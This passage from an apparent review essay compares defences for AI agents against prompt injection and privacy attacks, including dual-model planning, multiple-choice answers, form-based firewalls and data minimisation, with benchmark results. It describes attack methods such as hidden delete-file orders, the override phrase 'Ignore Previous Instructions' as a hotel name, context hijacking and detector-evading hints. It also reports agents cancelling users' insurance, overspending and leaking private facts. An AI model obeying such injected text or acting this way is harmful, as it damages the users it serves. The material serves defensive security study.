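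Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. They paired these tasks with attacks hidden in the data that the agent reads. With the model GPT-4o, an ordinary agent fell for 152 attacks. FIDES without its policy checks fell for 21, and with the checks for none. The ordinary agent also fell for none once it had the checks, so hiding data in variables wasn't what brought the number to zero. It mainly allowed the agent to go on working while the checks were in force, as the share of tasks completed without an attack shows:

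| Environment | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

On average, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than the ordinary agent with checks, but far fewer than the ordinary agent without them. It did worse on travel because the policy permits many travel tools even after the agent has read untrusted text, and because GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks.

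The security result depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so the labels matched the attacks. A company would have to guess which of its data an attacker could alter.

CaMeL also blocks attacks but completes fewer tasks. Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) tested it on AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Flash in *Twin Agent*. The undefended agent completed 61.9 per cent of tasks, and 41.5 per cent of attacks on it succeeded. CaMeL completed 30.9 per cent of tasks, and no attacks succeeded. To save money, they gave the privileged model three attempts instead of ten, which they say lowered its task completion rate from about 35 per cent in the original CaMeL paper. They were comparing CaMeL with their own design, and their results can't be compared directly with those for FIDES because the models were different.

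Both tests used attacks that were written in advance and didn't adapt to the defence. This weakens them less than it would weaken a test of a classifier, because a check on labels doesn't depend on how persuasive the text is. An adaptive attacker would instead look for a harmful action that the policy permits.

### When the answers have to shape the plan

Plan-first designs such as CaMeL have trouble when a reply has to change the steps, as when the hotel is full on the 15th and offers the 16th. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) shows that even a harmless error can require a new plan. In one of its examples, an agent has to fetch sales figures from a web address that the company has retired. A competent agent would respond to the error message by looking for the new address, but an agent with a fixed plan keeps trying the old one.

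The planner can write some branches beforehand. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the split to agents that operate a computer screen. The privileged model writes the whole plan at once, including checks such as whether the login page is showing. A quarantined model's yes or no then determines which branch the system follows. The travel assistant could likewise plan to try the 16th if the 15th is full.

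Xiang and colleagues find two faults with this. Nobody can list every turn a task might take, and an attacker who controls the answer can choose the branch. The second fault seems less serious for the traveller, since the attacker can choose only among branches that the privileged model wrote, and his choice does no harm if they are all harmless. The first is harder to avoid in a conversation, where the other party may raise almost anything.

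Xiang and colleagues found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan or permissions midway. Costa and colleagues, using a broader criterion, found that the right steps depend on what the agent reads in over 40 per cent of the banking and Slack tasks but only 10 per cent of the travel tasks. Real negotiations over a room would require the agent to adapt to what it reads far more often, so CaMeL's AgentDojo score probably overstates how well it would handle them.

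Xiang and colleagues conclude that some information has to flow from the quarantined side to the privileged side, and that the research problem is how to restrict it. Hu and colleagues restrict its length in Twin Agent, where the quarantined model reads the untrusted text, follows the privileged model's progress, and sends the privileged model short hints about what to do next. A detector checks each hint for injections.

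A test of this approach used 232 software bugs, each with a bug report containing a hidden order to delete a file or write a secret code into the project. The undefended agent, running on GPT-5.2, fixed 61.2 per cent of the bugs and obeyed 97 per cent of the orders. When the quarantined model couldn't communicate at all, the agent obeyed no orders and fixed no bugs. With hints of up to 100 characters, the agent fixed 62.5 per cent of the bugs and still obeyed no orders, at about twice the undefended agent's running cost.

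Hu and colleagues attacked their own design. They used a model to refine malicious hints over many attempts, and added text to the bug report telling the quarantined model to copy the hints. In separate tests, the quarantined model copied them every time. In the full system, malicious hints got past the detector in 57 of the 232 tasks, and the privileged model followed the instructions in them in 11 of the 232 (4.7 per cent). None of those 11 attacks succeeded when the researchers reran each one five times, so chance played a part. But a seller who can keep sending messages gets many chances, and a sentence of 100 characters is long enough to hold an instruction.

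### Closed questions

The privileged model can avoid reading sentences from the quarantined model by asking it multiple-choice questions with numbered answers. The quarantined model reads the hostile message and returns only the number of an answer. Costa and colleagues include a version of this in FIDES, where the planner can request a yes or no or a choice from a list. Iskhakov (2025), in *The Archestra Dual LLM Pattern*, compares the method to the children's game Guess Who?, in which players identify a hidden character through yes-or-no questions.

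Suppose the Berlin hotel sends a long message about its renovation, its premium package and the dates it has free. The privileged model sends the quarantined model a multiple-choice question about whether the hotel has a room on the requested dates. The options are (1) yes, (2) no, but on nearby dates, (3) no, and (4) unclear. The quarantined model returns 2. The privileged model then requests the earliest date, with the 16th, the 17th, the 18th and "other or unclear" as the options. The quarantined model returns the 16th, and the privileged model can check the traveller's calendar for that day. The hotel's message has changed the plan, but the privileged model hasn't read any of it.

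A choice among four answers carries at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so ten such questions carry at most 20 bits, or 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sequences of answers. The limit holds even when each question depends on the previous answers, because every question still has only four possible outcomes. The hotel can steer the assistant through any of these sequences, but the privileged model wrote every question and answer in them. The hotel can't add an instruction to send a passport number to a certain address, because no answer contains such an instruction. At 7 bits per character, 20 bits is less than three characters of plain text, while one of Twin Agent's 100-character hints could carry up to 700 bits.

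For the limit to hold, the controller has to check that each reply is a single number from the list. Treating any malformed reply as "unclear" keeps the total for ten questions at 20 bits. If the controller reports malformed replies as errors instead, each question has a fifth outcome, and ten questions can carry about 23 bits (10 × log₂ 5).

The answer options must also come from the privileged model or a trusted list. If the system copies the hotel's room names into the options, the hotel can write text that the privileged model will read. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggested that a programming agent could safely read function names from untrusted documentation if they were no longer than 30 characters. Willison (2025) doubted this in a post with the same title, because an attacker could invent a name that reads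 like a command. If the assistant needs a hotel's exact name or address, the controller can hold it in a variable that the privileged model never opens. A related approach turns the whole message into fixed fields, which can hold values such as prices and dates as well as choices.

Numbered answers can carry little information, but how well an assistant works with them alone is much less certain. Iskhakov, chief technology officer of Archestra, shows his company's product using this method to handle a malicious report on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. He says that it rarely has to fall back on asking a person, but gives no figures. Costa and colleagues left restricted answers out of the version of FIDES they tested because most AgentDojo tasks didn't need them. Hu and colleagues suspect that such a fixed format often loses information the task needs, since a long text mixes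 relevant and irrelevant information. As they allowed longer hints, their own agent fixed more bugs but became easier to attack.

### False answers

A counterparty can still make an answer false. The hotel may lie, writing that a booking is refundable when it isn't. Or it may state the terms truthfully but add a hidden instruction that makes the quarantined model report "refundable" anyway. A second model that reads the message separately might catch the hidden instruction, though the same trick could fool both. Rereading the message won't expose a lie, because the message does say that the booking is refundable. Detecting the lie requires another source, such as the terms on a booking service that the traveller trusts.

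An outsider who controls only a few bits can still cause serious harm. Iskhakov correctly argues that numbers can't contain instructions, but a number can select one. If the question is whether to pay the deposit now, a single bit is enough to lose the money. Costa and colleagues suggest that a policy may let a yes-or-no answer drawn from untrusted text influence a consequential action, since the outsider's influence is limited to one bit. In their example, the agent creates a calendar entry when an email asks for a meeting. A false yes does little damage there, but the same policy would be a poor choice for payments.

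### What the questions reveal

When the privileged model asks a question about the hotel's message, the hotel sees the question only if the message didn't answer it and the assistant sends it on. If the assistant asks whether the trip would cost under 1,000 euros, 1,000 to 1,500, 1,500 to 2,000, or more, those ranges give the hotel a good clue to the traveller's budget. A question about step-free access, sent just after the assistant has opened the traveller's health records, may reveal something about her health.

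The labels in FIDES don't fully prevent this. They guarantee that secret data won't flow directly into a message that an unauthorised person can read, but an observer may still learn something from which actions the agent takes, or in what order. Costa and colleagues say that preventing this as well would essentially mean forbidding any action that outsiders can observe once the agent has used a tool that may read secret data. For example, an assistant that had opened the traveller's calendar could never write to a hotel again.

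An easier precaution is to write the questions before the assistant opens any private records and send every hotel the same list, so the list can't depend on her health or bank balance. The assistant can ask for a total price without offering ranges, and code can privately compare the reply with her budget. Hotels will have to answer some questions that don't matter to her, and any follow-up question will still reveal a little about what she wants.

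### Writing options with a tolerable worst answer

Since the hotel may control every answer, the designer should assume it gives the most damaging answer to each question and work out what the assistant would do next. If the traveller couldn't accept that result, the designer should change the question or the action that follows it.

For instance, the assistant might ask whether the hotel needs a passport number, and send the number if the answer is yes. A dishonest hotel will always make sure the answer is yes. It would be safer to ask what the hotel requires before it confirms, and to allow four answers: "nothing more", "a deposit", "an identity document" and "something else". Any answer except "nothing more" would pause the booking until the traveller decides. The worst answer then delays her by a minute or two.

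Questions should be about facts, and the privileged model should make the judgements. If the assistant asks whether this is the best offer, the hotel can in effect decide for the traveller. The assistant can instead ask whether breakfast is included and how far the hotel is from the station, so that the privileged model can compare the answers with those from other hotels.

The system should also check an answer again before acting on it. Suppose the quarantined model reports that a room costs between 100 and 130 euros a night. That is enough to keep the hotel on the shortlist, but before the assistant pays, code should compare the actual charge with the 130 euros and stop the payment if the charge is higher. A false answer can then keep the hotel under consideration, but it can't make the assistant pay more than the reported maximum.

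Every list needs an answer for "unclear" or "something else", or the quarantined model will have to choose an option that doesn't fit when it reads an unexpected offer. For example, a hotel might offer a free move to its sister hotel because of building work, and the list might have no option for that. If the model chooses "something else", the assistant can show the traveller the original message, without links or images, and let her decide. The hotel can then try to persuade her directly, and if this happens with every message, she gains little over writing to the hotel herself.

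## Turning incoming messages into fixed fields

Multiple-choice questions work when the assistant knows what to ask, but a seller's offer usually contains a dozen facts, and asking about them one by one is slow. The Language Converter Firewall, which Abdelnabi and colleagues first described in 2025 and revised in 2026, sits between the seller's agent and the assistant and converts each incoming message into a completed form that follows a structured protocol. The assistant reads the form and never sees the seller's wording.

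### How the form works

Each form serves one kind of task, such as travel planning. A specification lists every permitted field and the values that may go in it. Values come in four kinds:

- Enumerated: one item from a fixed list. A room, for instance, is standard, superior, deluxe, a suite or "other".
- Typed: a number or a date, sometimes within a range. A star rating is a whole number from 1 to 5.
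- Composite: typed values in a fixed arrangement, such as one date followed by "to" and another date.
- String: free text, which the specification allows only for names, such as those of hotels and airlines.

The forms are long. Those in the experiments had between 112 and 217 fields, depending on the domain.

A language model first reads each message alongside the specification, without access to the earlier conversation, and fills in a draft form. Ordinary code then checks the draft one field at a time, deleting any field that the specification doesn't list and any value of the wrong kind. It keeps a composite value only if every part passes. Finally, the code replaces every name with a label such as hotel_1.

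A hostile seller can hijack the converting model, as it can any quarantined model, but the code still checks whatever the model writes.

### A hostile offer, stage by stage

Abdelnabi and colleagues illustrate this with a message about a trip to Berlin from 15 to 18 March. The travel company's agent recommends two central hotels. The Marriott Potsdamer Platz has four stars and a spa, and costs 145 euros a night with breakfast. The Hampton Inn has three stars and costs 89 euros. The agent says it noticed that the traveller works in technology, and asks for her employer's name because a corporate rate might save her 15 to 20 per cent. It also asks for her usual travel budget.

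The converting model drafts a form that includes the manipulative parts, making up extra fields to hold them. The code then checks the draft:

| Field in the draft | Value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 15 to 18 March | Kept: both dates are valid |
| Hotel name | Marriott Potsdamer Platz | Replaced with hotel_1 |
| Star rating | 4 | Kept: a whole number from 1 to 5 |
| Price per night | 145.0 | Kept: a number |
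| Breakfast included | Yes | Kept: a permitted answer |
| Employer's name needed | Yes | Deleted: no such field |
| Note from the agent | Corporate rates for technology companies | Deleted: no such field |
| Persuasive context | Savings of 15 to 20 per cent | Deleted: no such field |
| Budget confirmation needed | Yes | Kept: a permitted field and answer |

The assistant receives two hotels with their prices and features, and a note that the seller wants to confirm a budget. If it replies that it would like hotel_1, the code replaces the label with the Marriott's name before sending the message. The code always gives the same name the same label, so the assistant can refer back to a hotel later. If a hotel were named "Ignore Previous Instructions", the assistant would see only a label such as hotel_3.

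The labels also stop the attacks described in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), in which text inside one field imitates the punctuation of the surrounding data so that a model mistakes part of it for a separate field. The attacker can't do this with a label because the code writes it. However, an assistant that is given only the label hotel_1 can't use any information it has about Marriott hotels, and can't look up reviews unless code searches under the real name.

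The fixed fields still allow the question about the budget because honest travel agents ask it too. A second component, the Data Abstraction Firewall, helps limit what the assistant can reveal in reply by reducing the user's data before the assistant sees it.

The published example also appears to contain a mistake. In the final form, hotel_2 includes breakfast, although the seller's message promised breakfast only at the Marriott. This may just be a slip in preparing the example, but the code couldn't have caught it. The code checks only whether a value is allowed, so it would accept "yes" whatever the original message said.

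### Learning the fields from honest conversations

Abdelnabi and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 derive the 200 fields from logs of conversations in which the external agent was honest. The model read one conversation at a time and refined its list after each. For every kind of information, it decided whether the possible values could be listed and, if not, which type they should have. The logs covered two invented users in each domain, with four conversations per user.

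The researchers deliberately left out conversations containing attacks. If the model had read one in which a seller demanded a full medical history, it might have added a field for that, and the code would then have let such demands through. They also suggest a person could review the fields and remove any that are too broad, such as a general request for the user's details.

The drawback is that eight honest conversations won't include everything an honest seller might need to say. Suppose a small hotel warns that its reception closes at 8 p.m. If the form has no field for this, the code deletes the warning, and a traveller who arrives later finds the door locked.

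Even the fields that exist lose detail. The travel form describes a cancellation policy as free, partial fee or non-refundable. A booking that she can cancel free of charge until 10 March and for half the price afterwards doesn't fit any of these. Abdelnabi and colleagues would add honest examples when a form proves too restrictive and remove fields when it proves too permissive. Somebody has to notice the problem first, so the system should keep a record of what it deletes.

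### The ConVerse benchmark

Two of the firewall's designers also helped build *ConVerse* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025), the benchmark used to test it. *ConVerse* simulates conversations between a user's assistant and an outside company's agent. It has 12 invented users, four each for travel, real estate and insurance. The assistant can read the user's emails, calendar, and medical and financial records, and can take actions such as sending email or cancelling insurance. The outside agent has a catalogue of 158 to 184 options in each domain.

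The benchmark contains 864 attacks. In 611 of them, the outside agent tries to obtain private information. In the other 253, which the benchmark calls security attacks, it tries to make the assistant take a harmful action or accept a bad deal. About 61 per cent of the security attacks are upselling, 24 per cent are denial of service (here mostly cancelling things the user already has), and 15 per cent involve sending harmful emails in the user's name.

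The attacks look like ordinary customer service. In the conversations that Gomaa and colleagues examined closely, the outside agent usually gave useful advice for a turn or two before making its real request, and often cited a "standard protocol". One user had asked the assistant to assess their sports insurance and suggest improvements. The outside agent offered a better policy, then proposed cancelling the old one to avoid paying twice. The assistant cancelled it, along with some extended medical cover, without checking that the new policy covered rock climbing and diving.

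GPT-5 judges every attack against an objective written in advance. For upselling, it checks whether the final plan contains the unwanted service. For unauthorised actions, it checks the log to see whether the assistant took them.

The benchmark measures task utility in two ways. Coverage is the share of the plan's required parts that the assistant completed. The plan rating is the average score of the options it chose. Claude Sonnet 4 had scored the options for each user beforehand. For example, Athens scored 9 and Zurich 4 for a climber and diver on a medium budget.

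Without protection, half of the upselling attempts in the travel domain and 70 per cent of the email attacks succeeded against GPT-5. Only about 2 per cent of the travel security attacks succeeded against Claude Haiku 3.5, but it completed 64 per cent of the required parts of the plan.

### Security results

Abdelnabi and colleagues tested four models with both firewalls switched on. These are the results for security attacks in the travel domain:

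| Model | Attack success rate, without → with | Coverage, without → with | Plan rating, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.32% → 3.26% | 95.44% → 97.00% | 7.71 → 8.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.58% → 2.33% | 90.29% → 86.88% | 7.81 → 8.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.95% → 1.15% | 78.87% → 91.13% | 7.38 → 7.84 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.35% → 1.10% | 94.25% → 98.12% | 8.10 → 8.30 |

Across all three domains, GPT-5's attack success rate fell from 60.39 to 3.42 per cent.

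The researchers also tested each firewall separately with GPT-5 on the travel attacks. The Data Abstraction Firewall reduced the rate to 30.77 per cent, and the language converter reduced it to 1.09 per cent. The converter therefore seems to provide nearly all the protection against security attacks.

With both firewalls, the rate was 3.26 per cent, or three successes in 92 attempts, compared with one in 92 with the first firewall alone. This difference could easily be chance, because the 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap heavily. They run from about 1.1 to 9.2 per cent with both firewalls and from about 0.2 to 5.9 per cent with one.

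The converter works because a seller who wants the assistant to cancel a meeting or email an employer has to ask, and a form based on honest travel conversations is unlikely to have a field for such a request. The converter also removes sales pressure for the same reason. In one real-estate conversation without the firewalls, Claude Sonnet 4 accepted a house $35,000 over budget after the outside agent predicted rapid price growth and mentioned two rival buyers. With the firewalls, the assistant saw the price, the size and the number of bedrooms, and asked for something cheaper.

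Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest that plans improved because the assistants had less irrelevant material to read and fewer manipulations to distract them. This is plausible, but the utility figures come from conversations in which the outside agent was attacking. An unprotected assistant that buys an unsuitable package also gets a lower plan rating, so part of the improvement may simply reflect the attacks that failed. The figures are weaker evidence of how much the converter reduces utility when the seller is honest. With the converter alone, GPT-5's plan rating rose to 8.34, while its coverage was 94.49 per cent, about one percentage point lower than without protection.

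The converter also needs an extra model call for each incoming message, while the code's check takes less than a millisecond. The researchers used large, expensive models for the conversion and think a smaller one trained for the purpose could do it.

In each test, the same model played the assistant, the outside agent and the simulated user's environment, so that a difference in ability between the two sides couldn't explain the results. But this means GPT-5's 55 per cent reflects its skill as an attacker as well as its weakness as a defender, and Claude Sonnet 4 may have done well partly because it faced a less effective opponent. The results also don't show how an assistant would fare against a much stronger model. All four models date from 2025, and their developers have since released newer ones.

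The attacks were also designed for unprotected assistants. An adaptive attacker who had seen the form would stop asking for the employer's name and focus on what the form allows.

### What still gets through

Abdelnabi and colleagues argue that their guarantees hold however sophisticated an attack is, because the assistant never receives arbitrary natural language. The argument is sound for prompt injection by text, provided the code has no bugs. But it doesn't extend to manipulation in general, because a seller can also manipulate the assistant through permitted values.

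The researchers examined every security attack that succeeded despite the firewalls. About three quarters were preference manipulation, mostly in insurance. The outside agent offered an add-on that was a real product, with a correctly completed form, and the assistant accepted it although the user didn't need it. In the remaining quarter, the assistant made a mistake that the outside agent had done nothing to cause. For instance, when a user asked it to tell a manager that the user would be unavailable, it included details of the user's holiday. So every failure that began with an outside agent's message involved an offer that the form permitted.

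The researchers think a firewall can't distinguish useful add-ons from useless ones, so the assistant has to judge which fit the user's preferences. That is fair, but the traveller could make the judgement easier by listing the add-ons she would consider. Code could then delete the others before the assistant sees them. She would occasionally miss an add-on that she would have liked but hadn't thought of.

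The order of the options can also influence an assistant. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), researchers gave shopping agents product data without a web page. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one product 4.1 per cent of the time when it was eighth on the list, and about seven times as often when it was first. The converter's code doesn't rearrange options, so a seller could put its most profitable hotel at the top. Shuffling the options or sorting them by price would remove this advantage.

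*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* also found that agents discounted advertising but trusted endorsements from the shopping platform, so a "recommended" field would be dangerous if the seller could fill it in. Prices can have a similar effect. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) cites an earlier simulation in which sellers told to anchor (open with a figure that pulls the negotiation their way) obtained higher final prices. Fixed fields would not prevent this, because an opening price is a number and passes every check.

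As with numbered answers, a seller can still lie, for instance by entering 89 euros for a room that costs 140. Abdelnabi and colleagues exclude such lies from the threats their firewall is meant to stop. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025), which describes a similar system, also excludes misleading inputs. In ConVerse, the assistants had no trusted source for checking what the outside agent told them, so the low attack success rates are not evidence of protection against fraud.

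The converter may even make a lie more convincing. An urgent, gushing message about an unbelievable bargain may make a reader suspicious, but after conversion the bargain looks like any other offer. Abdelnabi and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that an assistant could benefit from such warning signs only if it could notice the pressure without giving in to it.

This reply is convincing for GPT-5, which fell for half the upselling even though it saw the sellers' full wording, but less so for a model that usually resists. The system could still keep some of the warning signs, because its code can record what it deletes. It could count how often each seller asks for something forbidden and show the assistant only that number. The traveller might reasonably avoid a company that has asked for her employer's name, her passport and her prescriptions.

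Abdelnabi and colleagues also point out that fraud is an old problem in any market where sellers know more than buyers. Existing protections include booking confirmations, checks by platforms, legal liability and reviews. These work well if the traveller books through a well-known site that will refund her. They help less when the other party is an agent that nobody can identify or sue, and the researchers admit that future networks of agents may lack these protections.

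For such cases, they suggest checking figures against a trusted source and flagging implausible ones, such as a five-star hotel in central Paris for 30 euros a night. The second check would miss a small lie, such as an extra star. Code can also compare fields with each other. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) has a model extract only the data that an agent needs, in a required format and subject to logical constraints. For the Berlin trip, one constraint might be that three nights at 145 euros must total 435 euros. This would expose a hidden fee, but it would miss false prices that add up correctly.

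### Which tasks fit a form

According to Abdelnabi and colleagues, the converter's guarantees are strongest when most of what people need to say can be listed in advance, as in travel, real estate and insurance. The shop's refunds also fit this description.

Jacob and colleagues tried their version on three tasks that show the limits of fixed fields. Their quarantined model can pass whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed set to the privileged model, but not free text. They also limit the length of any list so that an attacker can't encode a message in a long series of numbers.

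Messages about arranging a meeting are easy to reduce to fixed fields. The quarantined model reads the other person's emails and returns the one-hour slots they suggested. The privileged model compares these with the user's calendar, then accepts one or proposes others. The meeting's description stays in a variable that the privileged model never reads, because choosing a time doesn't depend on it.

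Product reviews fit less well into fixed fields. The quarantined model gives each review two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for how relevant it is. The shopping agent sees the median of each. A hostile reviewer can give his own review any score, but one score hardly moves the median when there are many reviews. However, the shopper loses the reviews' content. If ten reviewers warn that a pair of shoes runs small, the agent sees only a somewhat lower score.

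Fixing a software bug needs a much more complex design. The quarantined model reduces the bug report to a category, an estimate of how complex the repair is, and the files and line numbers where the fault may lie. These fields leave out most of the report's explanation, so a planner that hasn't read the report explores the code and writes three possible repair plans. A quarantined judge that has read the report then picks the best plan by number. The planner can recover some of the missing information because the fault is in the code. A hotel's reason for refusing a date, however, may appear only in the hotel's message, in which case no planner could recover it.

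Fixed fields work worst when the agent needs the text itself, as in editing, legal argument or joint research. Abdelnabi and colleagues expect that forms for such tasks would have many more string fields, and that replacing the strings with labels might make the agent less useful. For example, an editing assistant that receives only the label paragraph_1 can forward the paragraph but can't edit it, because it can't see the text.

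They don't settle which tasks suit a form and which don't. A company could test this for its own tasks by converting a sample of past conversations with honest customers into forms and asking experienced staff to handle them from the forms alone. If the staff keep needing the original messages, the agent will need them too.

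## Limiting what the agent can reveal

Fixed fields can keep a seller from asking for a traveller's passport number, but they don't stop the traveller's assistant from volunteering information. Abdelnabi and colleagues note that assistants tend to give more detail than a question requires, even when nobody is pressing them. The surest remedy is to withhold private facts from the assistant, since it can't disclose information it doesn't have.

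*Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in agents that work with data, points out that agents often hold broader permissions than any single task requires. A misdirected agent can then reach data unrelated to its current request. The traveller's assistant, for example, doesn't need her bank statements to find a hotel for three nights, but it is hard to decide which facts it does need.

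### What a task may share

The usual test for what an agent may reveal comes from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) argues that people who gather or pass on information should follow the norms of the context it belongs to. Nissenbaum was writing about public surveillance, but researchers have since applied the idea to agents.

*AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) breaks each flow of information into parts: the sender, the receiver, the person it concerns, the type of information, the surrounding activity, and the terms on which the sender shares it. When the traveller gives her doctor a list of her medicines in confidence, the flow is appropriate. If her assistant sends the same list to a hotel, the receiver and the activity have changed and the flow is no longer appropriate. It would also be wrong for the doctor to send the list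 to the traveller's employer, because that would break the terms on which she shared it.

Nissenbaum's test allows the assistant to share the traveller's dates with the hotel without asking her, and to withhold her medicines. The older definitions of privacy quoted in Shmatikov's lecture slides, *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, don't help an assistant much. If privacy meant control over information about oneself, the assistant would have to ask the traveller about every fact, and if it meant a limit on other people's access, the safest assistant would tell the hotel nothing.

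However, someone still has to decide what the norms are. Bagdasarian and colleagues used Google's Gemini Ultra to classify which of 26 kinds of personal information a user could properly share in each of eight tasks, such as booking a restaurant table or preparing for a doctor's appointment. The model labelled six kinds inappropriate in every task, including religion and home address, and no kind appropriate in all of them. It also labelled holiday preferences appropriate for a job applicant to share, on the grounds that an employer needs certainty when scheduling shifts. The researchers found this counter-intuitive but plausible. Two years later, *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) still lists as an open problem how to work out what data a plainly worded task requires.

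### Passing or blocking each item

AirGapAgent uses two models. Before the conversation starts, the first model, called the minimiser, reads the user's task and personal data and selects the data that the task needs. The second model talks to the outside party and has only the selected data. Nothing the outside party writes reaches the minimiser.

Bagdasarian and colleagues designed this to resist what they call context hijacking, where the outside party invents circumstances that would make a disclosure appropriate. In one of their examples, a restaurant tells the agent that aliens have invaded and will attack the Earth unless the agent reveals the user's age. An attacker would be more convincing posing as a clinic. The agent can't refuse every request for a personal fact, as it could for a password it must never reveal, because the user would want to share almost any such fact in some context.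 The attacker only has to convince the agent that this context applies.

The researchers invented 20 users and asked each agent about one fact at a time. With Gemini Ultra, an ordinary agent protected 94.4 per cent of the private facts when the questions were plain and 45.2 per cent under hijacking, while AirGapAgent protected 97.2 and 96.7 per cent respectively. With GPT-4, hijacking reduced AirGapAgent's protection from 97.0 to 86.8 per cent. The minimiser had evidently let some private facts through, and the second model withheld them when asked plainly but revealed them when given a convincing story.

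These models date from 2024 or earlier, and each attack was a single question. Gemini Ultra also labeled what counted as private, which probably inflated its own results.

The minimiser also needs a precise description of the task. When the researchers gave it only the general area, such as "recommendations" instead of a request for a film to watch tonight, protection fell from 96.8 to 68.6 per cent, even without any hijacking. "Find me a hotel in Berlin for 15 to 18 March" is therefore a safer instruction than "help me with travel".

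Withholding a fact from an agent doesn't always keep it secret, because the agent may guess it. In a harder version of the hijacking test, the minimiser withheld the user's gender in 73 per cent of cases, but the agent kept it private in only 39 per cent when answering in its own words. Bagdasarian and colleagues suggest that agents can infer facts like this from an email address that contains the user's name.

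A system can also score each item instead of making one yes-or-no judgement. *MINIM* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program on the user's device that decides which parts of a screen to send to a remote model. It predicts how sensitive each part is and how much the task needs it. The program is meant to keep the company running the model from seeing more than necessary, but the same two scores would suit a conversation with a seller. The agent could share a low-risk fact if it might be useful, but a medical record only if it was clearly necessary.

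### Making facts coarser

Passing or blocking works badly when a task needs part of a fact. Suppose that the traveller's records contain her street address, her age and a list of two medicines, an antidepressant and an adrenaline pen for a peanut allergy:

| Record | If the filter passes it | If the filter blocks it | A coarser version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street address in Paris | The seller can learn where she lives | The seller can't suggest a train | Departing from the Paris area |
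| Age: 34 | The seller can learn her exact age | The seller can't tell which fare applies | Adult |
| Antidepressant and adrenaline pen | The seller can learn about her mental health | A meal may contain peanuts | Has a peanut allergy |

Abdelnabi and colleagues built a Data Abstraction Firewall that produces the coarser versions. It uses separate rules for each kind of business because norms differ between them. Its travel rules let allergies through, but its real estate rules block them, since an estate agent has no use for them. An insurer that sets prices by age might need the exact age, 34.

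When the assistant looks something up in the traveller's records, the system sends the result to another model, which rewrites it according to the rules. The assistant receives only the rewritten version. Suppose a seller asks for her prescriptions as part of a "medical compatibility check". The assistant may believe the seller and search her medical records, but it will learn only about the allergy. The rewriting model receives only the records and the rules, not the assistant's query, which might repeat the seller's excuse.

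Filtering the assistant's replies would be harder. The assistant has already read the seller's message when it writes a reply, and may have adopted the seller's reasoning. The reply might explain that the hotel needs her prescriptions for a safety check, so a model judging it would read the seller's excuse in the assistant's words. The filter would also have to recognise the secret in any form, including a hint or a paraphrase. The rewriting model can leave out the antidepressant before the conversation has had any effect.

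This isolation protects the rewriting model from the seller, but the model can still make mistakes. Ordinary code checks every field that the Language Converter Firewall fills in, but no code checks the rewritten records. Abdelnabi and colleagues also assume that nobody has planted instructions in the user's data, which wouldn't hold for an inbox full of strangers' emails.

Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the rules by comparing honest conversations with attacks. The researchers expected honest conversations alone to produce permissive rules, and attacks alone to produce rules that blocked facts the task needs. The travel rules, which are 109 lines long, among other things let the agent reveal the budget for the current trip but not the user's spending history.

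### How much coarser facts helped

Abdelnabi and colleagues tested the firewalls on ConVerse's privacy attacks. These are the attack success rates for travel planning:

| Model | Without firewalls | With both firewalls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.51% | 7.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.16% | 9.18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.77% | 7.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.56% | 8.08% |

The models differed widely without the firewalls but only slightly with them, which suggests that the firewalls provided most of the protection. Protection was weaker outside travel. Averaged over travel, insurance and real estate, GPT-5's rate fell from 84.68 to 10.20 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 4's from 72.89 to 16.77 per cent. Abdelnabi and colleagues think necessary and private information may be harder to tell apart in insurance and real estate.

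GPT-5's rate on the travel attacks was 29.33 per cent with the Data Abstraction Firewall alone and 20.67 per cent with the language converter alone. The converter did at least as well even though it doesn't touch the user's data. It removes many of the seller's requests and all of the excuses for them, so the assistant has less reason to reveal that data. The confidence intervals overlap, so the test doesn't establish which firewall is better on its own.

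Abstraction and conversion seem to stop largely different attacks. Abstraction alone let through about 33 per cent of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded (29.33 ÷ 88.51), and conversion alone about 23 per cent (20.67 ÷ 88.51). If the two worked independently, attacks would succeed about 7 per cent of the time against both together (88.51 × 0.33 × 0.23), close to the measured 7.77 per cent.

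The researchers also adapted AirGapAgent's pass-or-block method to the same benchmark. On two of the four travel users, 67.3 per cent of privacy attacks succeeded against it, compared with 5.5 per cent against the two firewalls. This comparison favours the firewalls, because the pass-or-block system had no converter to remove the seller's requests and because the rules came from these two users' conversations. A fairer comparison is with the 29.33 per cent for abstraction alone, although that figure covers all four users. Sharing coarser facts still protects privacy much better than pass-or-block, but the gap is smaller than in the first comparison.

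The pass-or-block system failed most often, at 76.2 per cent, on facts useful for the task, because it judged them relevant and passed them in full. It also failed on 64.6 per cent of attacks on unrelated facts, which a relevance filter ought to stop. One likely reason is that real records mix useful and private details in the same document, whereas AirGapAgent's original tests used a list of separate facts.

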